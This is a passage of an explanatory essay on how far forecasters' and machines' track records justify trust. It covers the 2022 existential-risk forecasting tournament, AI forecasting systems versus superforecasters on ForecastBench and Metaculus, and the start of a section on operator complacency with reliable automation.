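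This is a strong argument about public safety on the same streets. An injury in a strange situation is no worse than the same injury in an ordinary one, and the average weights each situation by how often it occurs in actual driving. Banning the cars from city streets because of a few alarming videos would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. The average therefore nearly settles whether Waymo's cars should keep replacing human drivers where they already operate.

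An injury rate counts only harm that has already happened. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, so the crash counts toward the rate. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody adds nothing to the rate, even if a child was about to step out. If such passes are dangerous, they will eventually cause injuries that show up in the rate, but a regulator can act on the passes without waiting for that.

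The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Injuries in a city could fall by 82% while the danger to road workers increased, and the workers could reasonably object. The average excludes harm other than crashes, too. San Diego's transit agency opposed Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, and cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The utilities commission ruled the objection outside the scope of its review.

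Waymo says the crash comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgement before each software release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

Neither the crash record nor the videos show whether the freeway ban makes the public safer. Some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now ride with human drivers. If the cars are much safer than human drivers on open freeways, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents, even though it protects road workers. Answering this would require the cars' injury rate on freeways, including closures, and Waymo has not driven enough freeway miles to estimate it.

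## Superforecasters and the pace of AI progress

People who forecast world events can have track records as detailed as any machine's. The best-known records belong to superforecasters, people chosen for exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 a group of them forecast the progress of AI, which then advanced much faster than they expected. AI specialists were surprised too, and the forecasts that missed have more in common than their subject, so the misses don't necessarily show that superforecasters' skill is limited to politics and economics.

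### How the Good Judgment Project found them

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament for five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it with thousands of volunteers. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyses the first two years. IARPA chose the 199 questions from those years, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within about three months. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed.

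The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), twice the usual range for yes-or-no questions. The average participant scored 0.30, compared with 0.53 for assigning equal probabilities to all possible answers. To see how much of the forecasters' accuracy was luck, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed. Over the remaining questions, the best group stayed ahead by more than half a standard deviation. The researchers also grouped the questions by region, format and duration. People who were accurate on one group of questions tended to be accurate on the others, so within world affairs a good record carried over to somewhat different questions.

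At the end of each year, the project designated the top 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters and put them in elite teams. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that these superforecasters stayed highly accurate year after year instead of slipping back towards the average. According to figures Kokotajlo takes from Tetlock's book, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in consecutive years was 0.65.

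Pure luck would have kept only 2% of them in the top 2%, so skill was clearly involved. But if scores followed a bell curve in both years, a correlation of 0.65 would keep only about 27% of the top group in place, not 70%. The elite teams probably explain part of the difference, because the project's experiments had shown that people forecast better in teams. The 70% figure describes superforecasters working together, and some of them might have fallen out of the top 2% if they had continued alone.

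Effort also mattered. A participant argues in *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?* that the top forecasters followed the news and kept revising, sometimes a few days before a question closed, when the answer was already clear. Weaker forecasters often left old forecasts unchanged. Mellers and colleagues likewise found that frequent updating predicted accuracy better than any other behaviour they measured. Updating helps an analyst who has to keep an estimate current, but it can't improve a forecast that must go two or three years without revision.

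### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament required forecasts of that kind. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, some about outcomes as late as 2100, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

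| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on every outcome, but they too gave each one less than an even chance. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

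Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule misses every large change, so its good average accuracy is no reason to trust it when a field is moving fast.

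Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions, though still far off. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The near-tie between the groups therefore depends in part on how many questions the organisers asked about each field.

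### Four misses or one

All four AI outcomes depended heavily on how good language models would become, so someone who underestimated that would probably be wrong on every line of the table. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would occur, but this is correct only if the outcomes are independent. Because they are linked, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities.

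The same problem affects the comparison with the experts. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' shows how strongly that outcome favours the experts. The four ratios are 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the questions were independent, the ratios could be multiplied together, and they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the questions amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The truth is probably closer to the lower range, so the four results give a reason to prefer AI experts on AI questions, but not a strong one.

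One likely source of the shared error is that the superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow slowly. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, they expected it to grow by 6% to 11% a year. A broader group of the tournament's experts expected 6% to 20%, while estimates from outside the tournament ranged from 34% to 91%. Forecasters who expect such slow growth in spending will tend to expect low scores on every benchmark.

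### The domain or the turning point

If superforecasters are specifically bad at forecasting AI, people should discount their AI forecasts in any year. But if they erred because the earlier trend had stopped being a good guide, people should be wary of any forecaster in any field where progress has just sped up.

The MATH forecasts are evidence for both explanations. In July 2022, while the tournament was under way, a language model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, notes that in the first round the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. They had not foreseen Minerva and raised their forecasts in the final round. The AI experts' first-round forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt notes that this may be only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

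Forecasts made after Minerva are a better test of domain knowledge, because by then the jump was public. In July 2022 Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, forecast the best scores for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, an open forecasting site, did about as well. Forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, had an extra month, yet the MMLU result fell far outside their range. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had publicly argued that combining two existing advances should already give about 74%. But Hypermind did better than Steinhardt on MATH. With only two questions, this only weakly suggests that specialists were quicker to see what the jump meant.

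Later forecasts show that progress on AI benchmarks can be predicted. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Here are their median forecasts for five benchmarks in coding, security, computer use and mathematics.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
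| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the median forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. Only the Cybench forecast missed badly. Scores on most of these benchmarks rose a lot during the year, so predicting no change would have done poorly.

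Most respondents were a different sort of forecaster, so this doesn't show that superforecasters had overcome a blind spot. AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, typically five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only about a year ahead. Respondents who expected human-level machines only after 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected them sooner. This reduces the concern that respondents may have been right about a fast year only because they expected fast progress, which would have made them wrong about a slow one.

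In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, and the best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. Both groups were forecasting the same subject and came from similar circles, so the main difference was whether they had seen the jump.

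The same survey's worst forecast was about money, as may also have been true in 2022. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date, which explains only some of the error. Epoch AI puts the correct figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold, and even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. The respondents were AI enthusiasts who forecast benchmark scores well, but they still misjudged revenue when its growth departed from its past rate.

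Many respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, compared with 58% for revenue. Each percentage is based on more than a hundred forecasts, but all the ranges for a given question are checked against the same outcome, so one lucky or unlucky year can make the whole group look better or worse calibrated than it is.

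By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that began in 2025, both groups answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May about the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4. Superforecasters expected AI to manage tasks of eight hours or more in 2028, and experts expected this in 2030.

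On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, the evaluation group METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That covered four fifths of the rise that the median superforecaster expected by the end of the year, with more than seven months left. The forecasts are for the longest horizon achieved, which can only go up, so the medians for both superforecasters and experts will probably prove too low. If both groups miss after superforecasters have caught up with the experts, that would suggest the cause is the speed of change rather than a weakness specific to people whose record comes from politics.

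On this evidence, the 2022 forecasts failed more because the trend changed than because the questions were about AI. Domain knowledge still mattered, mainly because it helped people notice the change. Users of forecasts can't know in advance whether a trend is about to break, but they can often see whether it has broken recently and how long a forecast must stand before anyone revises it. Both are better ways to group a superforecaster's past questions than whether they were about AI.

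### From short-run accuracy to 2100

The 2022 tournament's longest-range forecasts may never be scored. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe, whether or not it caused extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. A reader deciding which group to believe naturally looks at their track records.

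There is a fair case for using forecasters' records on some questions to judge their forecasts on others. The Good Judgment Project found that forecasters who were accurate on one kind of question tended to be accurate on others, which suggests that some of the skill is general. Kokotajlo argues that the habits behind this skill, such as starting from how often similar things have happened, look like good ways of finding the truth about anything. A record can also test a premise behind a forecast. If someone considers AI safe for this century because it will improve slowly, the pace of progress through 2025 weakens their case, whatever their score on other questions.

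In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason for preferring the lower numbers. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. The researchers think this fits people who look for confirmation when they are unlikely ever to face an embarrassing score. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers also tended to give lower risks, but the institute was still testing whether skill at predicting opinions is a sign of skill at predicting events.

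The first argument against relying on the records is that the forecasts looked too far ahead. Those for 2100 reached 78 years ahead, but in Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock says there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

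Forecasts of small probabilities are also hard to check, a problem that few of the Good Judgment Project's questions posed. Telling a 1% risk from a 6% risk takes many cases. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier for hospitals and cars, ruling out a 6% risk of extinction per century with 95% confidence would take 49 independent centuries without an extinction. The twenty-first century is only one case, and nobody could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct.

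Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that, in a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities and would surely be less affected, but we can't tell how much less from a good record on questions with answers between 10% and 90%.

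The most direct evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's own comparison of participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions with their views on risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the rest. This does not show that accuracy is useless for judging long-run risk. With 169 people, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.15 in either direction, and scores from 38 questions measure skill only roughly, partly because some of the questions were affected by the same unexpected development.

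Participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, and an outcome can't favour either group if both gave it the same probability. The worried group may simply think that very capable systems would be harder to control, which doesn't require AI to improve faster than sceptics expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk from AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked both groups to look for questions about events by 2030 that would separate their views and change their minds most. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends scoring forecasts of intermediate milestones and looking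 for early indicators of where AI is heading.

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions about 2030 could help show which group's view is more accurate. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' view by 9 to 1, more than any single result so far, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to 1. Neither answer would settle how dangerous such a system is, and most of the disagreement about 2100 is over that danger.

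## AI forecasting systems and what their scores measure

AI forecasting systems now compete with superforecasters on questions about elections, wars and prices. Each is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence before giving a probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes trying one. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

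During 2026, the best AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on the main public scoreboards. Whether that is a reason to trust the systems on a new question depends on which questions the scoreboards use and how much help the forecasters get. On the best-known scoreboard, half the questions come with a good forecast.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems on yes-or-no questions. Epoch AI points out that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are due.

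Each round has 500 questions. A program writes half of them from templates and public data series, on subjects such as share prices, interest rates and armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. People on a prediction market bet on events, and the price serves as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens trades at 36 cents, the market's forecast is 36%. With each market question, forecasters see the price (or the site's crowd forecast) from ten days before their own forecast is due.

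The institute converts Brier scores into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who says 50% every time scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 and the best AI system 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. Harford correctly notes that ordinary people and untuned models are much closer to guessing than to perfection, but nobody can get near 100 on questions that are truly uncertain. For example, if every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecaster says 70% every time, expects a Brier score of 0.21 and gets an index of about 54.

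Scores on different questions also need an adjustment for difficulty. In Harford's example, it is easier to say whether Scotland will declare independence within a few weeks than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, traced the adjustment for market questions through the benchmark's code. The main leaderboard measures a question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due, and the program subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error. If the price was 90% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.01. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of +0.03, which is worse than the market. The program averages these differences, adds back the market's average squared error over all questions, and converts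 the result to the index.

### Likely parity in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, collects forecasts from several models, has another model examine their reasoning, and then gives a final probability. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

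The institute tested each system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that two equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much, in this direction, about 14% of the time. None of the values is low enough to rule out equal accuracy. But a test based on few questions can seldom rule it out, even when accuracy does differ, and half of the superforecasters' total score came from only 57 market questions, those that had resolved by August. The other half came from 521 data questions.

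The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that they might shift as more questions resolved. Superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In mid-October, Harford reported that it was still gathering human forecasts, which cannot be scored until the questions resolve.

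### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days after the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies, so it has money at stake, but outsiders can check most of its claims.

It objected first that the AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts date from July 2024 and were made by people who worked largely alone and updated little. An earlier critique, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas even a basic paid job involves 16 or more. Since people forecast better in teams, matching these forecasts falls short of matching the best that people can do, though it is harder than matching a single superforecaster. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained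 that the benchmark compares one model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

The age of the human forecasts may matter less than it seems, at least on market questions, because the benchmark compares each forecaster with the market at the time. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now bet on these markets, today's systems are compared with a more accurate market and the adjustment favours the superforecasters. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters happened to get questions on which the market was easy to beat. Reweighting their questions to match the full pool hardly changed their margin.

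Good Judgment also objected that many of the questions are routine, whereas its clients ask about new situations with little data. Even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a climate database. The distinction is fair, and it limits what we can infer about the clients' questions from parity on ForecastBench, but it doesn't show that superforecasters would do better on them.

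Good Judgment's last complaint was that nobody had looked into whether the top systems were copying prices. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model saw, and that 26 of the 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

### What copying the price is worth

In August, Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting only the market price. Submitting the price from the due date would give an adjusted score of exactly zero. The market's average error over all questions was 0.0769, so the index would be 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or about 72.3. Forecasters see a price that is ten days older, and its average error is 0.0076 higher. Copying that price gives an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

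| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Institute's own test models, no price shown | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Exact copy of the displayed price | 70.93 |
| Exact copy of the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Superforecasters score 4.67 points higher than a forecaster who copies the displayed price, and Cassi's system scores 5.67 points higher. Always answering 50% earns a score of 50, and copying the price closes about four fifths of the gap between that and the highest score in the table. The institute's own test models, which lack the competing systems' research tools, gained about 16 points from seeing the price and would have gained more by submitting it unchanged.

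Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. With that many tests, some results will look significant by luck, so the analysis used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, no entry was significantly better than the market.

Dominus overstates the result by describing the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, because the test compares them with the due-date price. Someone who copied the displayed price would also score worse than the due-date price, by 0.0076 on average, so some of the 442 may have lost only because the due-date price reflected ten more days of news. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no better than the copier line. This simpler count uses the displayed price but makes no allowance for chance.

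Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that it is fair to leave these two uncorrected because other people had singled them out weeks before. That is right for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. The argument is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard, since the best of several hundred entries usually owes something to luck.

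The total score on market questions therefore combines the information in the price with what the forecaster added. Two systems could both score 71, one by copying the price and the other by careful research that never used it. Only the second would help a company predict whether a supplier will miss a deadline, since no market quotes a price for that. Scoring well above the line takes more than copying, but nobody has published a score for Cassi's system without the market price, because outside entrants don't run their systems both with and without it.

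Superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their market score is no better a measure of independent judgement than the AI systems' scores, although superforecasters have a long track record elsewhere.

Close agreement with the market does not prove that a system copied it. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. But half of all market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and two forecasters who know that an outcome is nearly certain will agree without consulting each other.

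A forecaster's index score can also change without any new forecasts. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no forecasts since 2024. Newer questions were harder for the market, which raised the average error that the program adds back for everyone. Comparing scores from different months is therefore a mistake, even for the same forecaster.

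### Which questions they are good at

AI systems reached the superforecasters' level on data questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board that scores only data questions. Good Judgment had warned in April against reading much into that board, because four Google DeepMind models had ranked above the superforecasters in March and three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved. Few people would hire a superforecaster to answer data questions, which suit a machine that can look up hundreds of series and calculate how often each has moved by a given amount.

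It is useful to group market questions by price, which a user can see before the outcome. If a market price of 2% is the correct probability, its expected squared error is about 0.02, so even a forecaster who foresaw every outcome could beat it by only about 0.02 on average. At a price of 50%, the possible improvement is 0.25. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by price and found that forecasters did best relative to the market when prices were closest to 50%. The difference between the groups closest to and furthest from 50% was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' overall margin over the market. Among the 90 strongest entries, it was only 0.013. Because nearly settled questions make up half the pool, the market score poorly summarizes how a system does on the open questions that people most want help with.

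The Financial Times tested a narrower type of question by comparing an AI system, the futures market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment and Harford both report that the AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment adds that the system's explanations listed market-based trackers as a main source. An earlier Financial Times analysis, quoted in Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*, found that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures in 2024 and 2025.

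This fits the idea that the AI system was repeating the market's view, but the AI comparison covers only about 14 decisions because the Federal Reserve schedules just eight a year. Good Judgment highlights September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI system dipped below 90%. When the cut came, a forecast of 100% scored 0.0064 better than one of 92%. A forecast of 100% always scores best when the event happens, so a few such cases can't show whether the certainty was justified.

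Elsewhere in finance, Alexander reports that an AI system from the company Preseen beat every human in Metaculus's contest on financial questions. In July he guessed that the best systems were very slightly ahead of the best people in finance and very slightly behind in everything else. AI systems could do better on many smaller financial questions than on the next rate decision, because futures traders have already worked hard on the rate decision and the smaller questions get far less attention.

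### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the two-year gap by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same week. In the contest that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site answered 99 questions. Their forecasts were hidden from the AI systems, known there as bots. Metaculus picked a team of ten bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot couldn't get into the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts and scored each yes-or-no question as

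100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that, on a typical question, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%, with a 95% interval for the score from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a summer result very close to a tie (p = 0.935).

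This is better evidence of independent skill than ForecastBench offers because the questions don't include a forecast, though bots that search the web may still find a market price where a public market exists. Professionals remained ahead of the bots when Wilson ranked individuals instead of teams. They took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

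The result applies to the ten best bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, no better than the 2024 team. Bots that had done well on one set of questions also did well on another set from the same weekly stream, so their track records were a good guide here. The results by question format are less reliable. In the spring the bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and ahead on questions that ask for a number (3.47), but there were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus puts little weight on these differences.

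In the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported on 22 August, with the summer Cup still running, that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

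### Leakage when testing on the past

Live contests are slow, so developers also use backtests, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. Later information can still get in, a problem called leakage. The model may have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to disregard what it knows does not reliably fix this. A news page with an old date may include a later correction, and a search engine may rank pages higher if they turned out to matter.

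A little leakage can change the ranking of forecasters with similar scores. Suppose a system would have a Brier score of 0.12 without leakage, but leaked answers reduce its error to zero on one question in ten. Its score becomes 0.108. That improvement of 0.012 is about two thirds of the superforecasters' margin over the market on ForecastBench.

A backtest can favor some models even when no answers leak. The forecasting company FutureSearch examined why Claude Opus 5 had done well in its backtest. Most of the model's wins came from correctly doubting that something would happen by a deadline, and a sample of its searches contained no terms whose importance became clear only later. Both findings suggest skill rather than foreknowledge. But the model's training had ended closer to the test dates than that of some rivals, so its training data covered that spring's news better. This may have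 helped it search for the right things even without knowledge of the outcomes. In live use a model's training data only gets older, so a backtest score can reflect an advantage that the model will soon lose.

The Financial Times test was also a backtest, with controls on what the model could know. Any leakage that got past those controls would have helped the AI system, so leakage can't explain why the system failed to beat the market, although it could explain how the system kept up with it.

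### Strange questions and unwelcome answers

These scores come mostly from questions that resolve within months. In July, Alexander argued that it would be foolish to doubt superforecasters, human or artificial, on ordinary questions such as who will win an election, but that there is much less evidence of their accuracy on distant, society-wide or very strange events. He had asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. People in his own movement were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside what the systems were good at, and admitted that rejecting their forecasts the first time they challenged him was "a bad look".

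He is right that no forecaster has a record on treaties of this kind, and that a good score on share prices and elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting them. But almost any unwelcome forecast concerns something unusual in some way, so a person can almost always find a reason to call it out of distribution.

One safeguard is to apply the rule to welcome and neutral forecasts as well. In the same article, Alexander asked whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecasts were 7% from FutureSearch, 8.8% from Preseen, and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. He found the agreement encouraging. But that question also extends 14 years ahead and depends on technology that doesn't exist, so anyone who sets aside the treaty forecast for being distant and strange should set this one aside too. Agreement among forecasters who reason in similar ways adds little, because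 they may share the same mistake. The rule would be harder to apply selectively if people wrote down in advance which features make a question too unusual, such as how far ahead it extends or whether anything like it has happened before.

A person who discounts a forecast also has to put something in its place. Suppose someone would have given the treaty 10% without consulting an AI system, and let w be the probability that the system's record carries over to questions like this one. A reasonable estimate is then

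w × 1% + (1 − w) × 10%

If w is one half, this gives 5.5%, and if w is one fifth, 8.2%. The forecast has no influence only if w is zero. Doubts about the record also don't indicate which way the system erred, so by themselves they are no reason to think the treaty is more likely than the person's initial 10%.

Alexander does have some evidence about direction, since AI specialists did better than superforecasters on the pace of AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a follow-up from November, adds that the best human and AI forecasters had that summer given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in mathematics in 2026. AI solved one within months. But those errors were about how fast AI improves. Whether two rival governments will sign a treaty is mostly a political question, and superforecasters have a strong record on politics. Faster AI progress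 might also alarm governments into an agreement or leave them no time to reach one.

Funding the campaign may also make sense despite a 1% forecast, if the treaty would be valuable enough and the money would make it more likely. A donor needs to know how much the campaign would raise the treaty's chances, which an overall probability doesn't show.

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" and found them significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Questions about cause and effect are even harder to score because history runs only once, so the institute is trying such questions in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision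 and play on many times. A game is easier to forecast than the world, but the drop in accuracy from ordinary questions to causal ones may be similar in both. Measuring that drop would give users a better basis for choosing w than how they feel about the answer.

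## Operators watching a reliable machine

People often guard against a machine's errors by having someone watch it and step in when it goes wrong. This fails if the person stops looking, and a good record is a reason to look less often. When people check a machine less after it has been reliable, psychologists call it complacency. Experiments since the early 1990s have repeatedly produced complacency, mostly in people who had other work to do at the same time, but it has been harder to show that these people were making a mistake.

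### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment, in which 40 people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, participants steered by hand to stay on a target, managed the fuel, and were responsible for a set of engine gauges. An automatic routine monitored the gauges and dealt with most malfunctions, and participants were supposed to notice any it missed.

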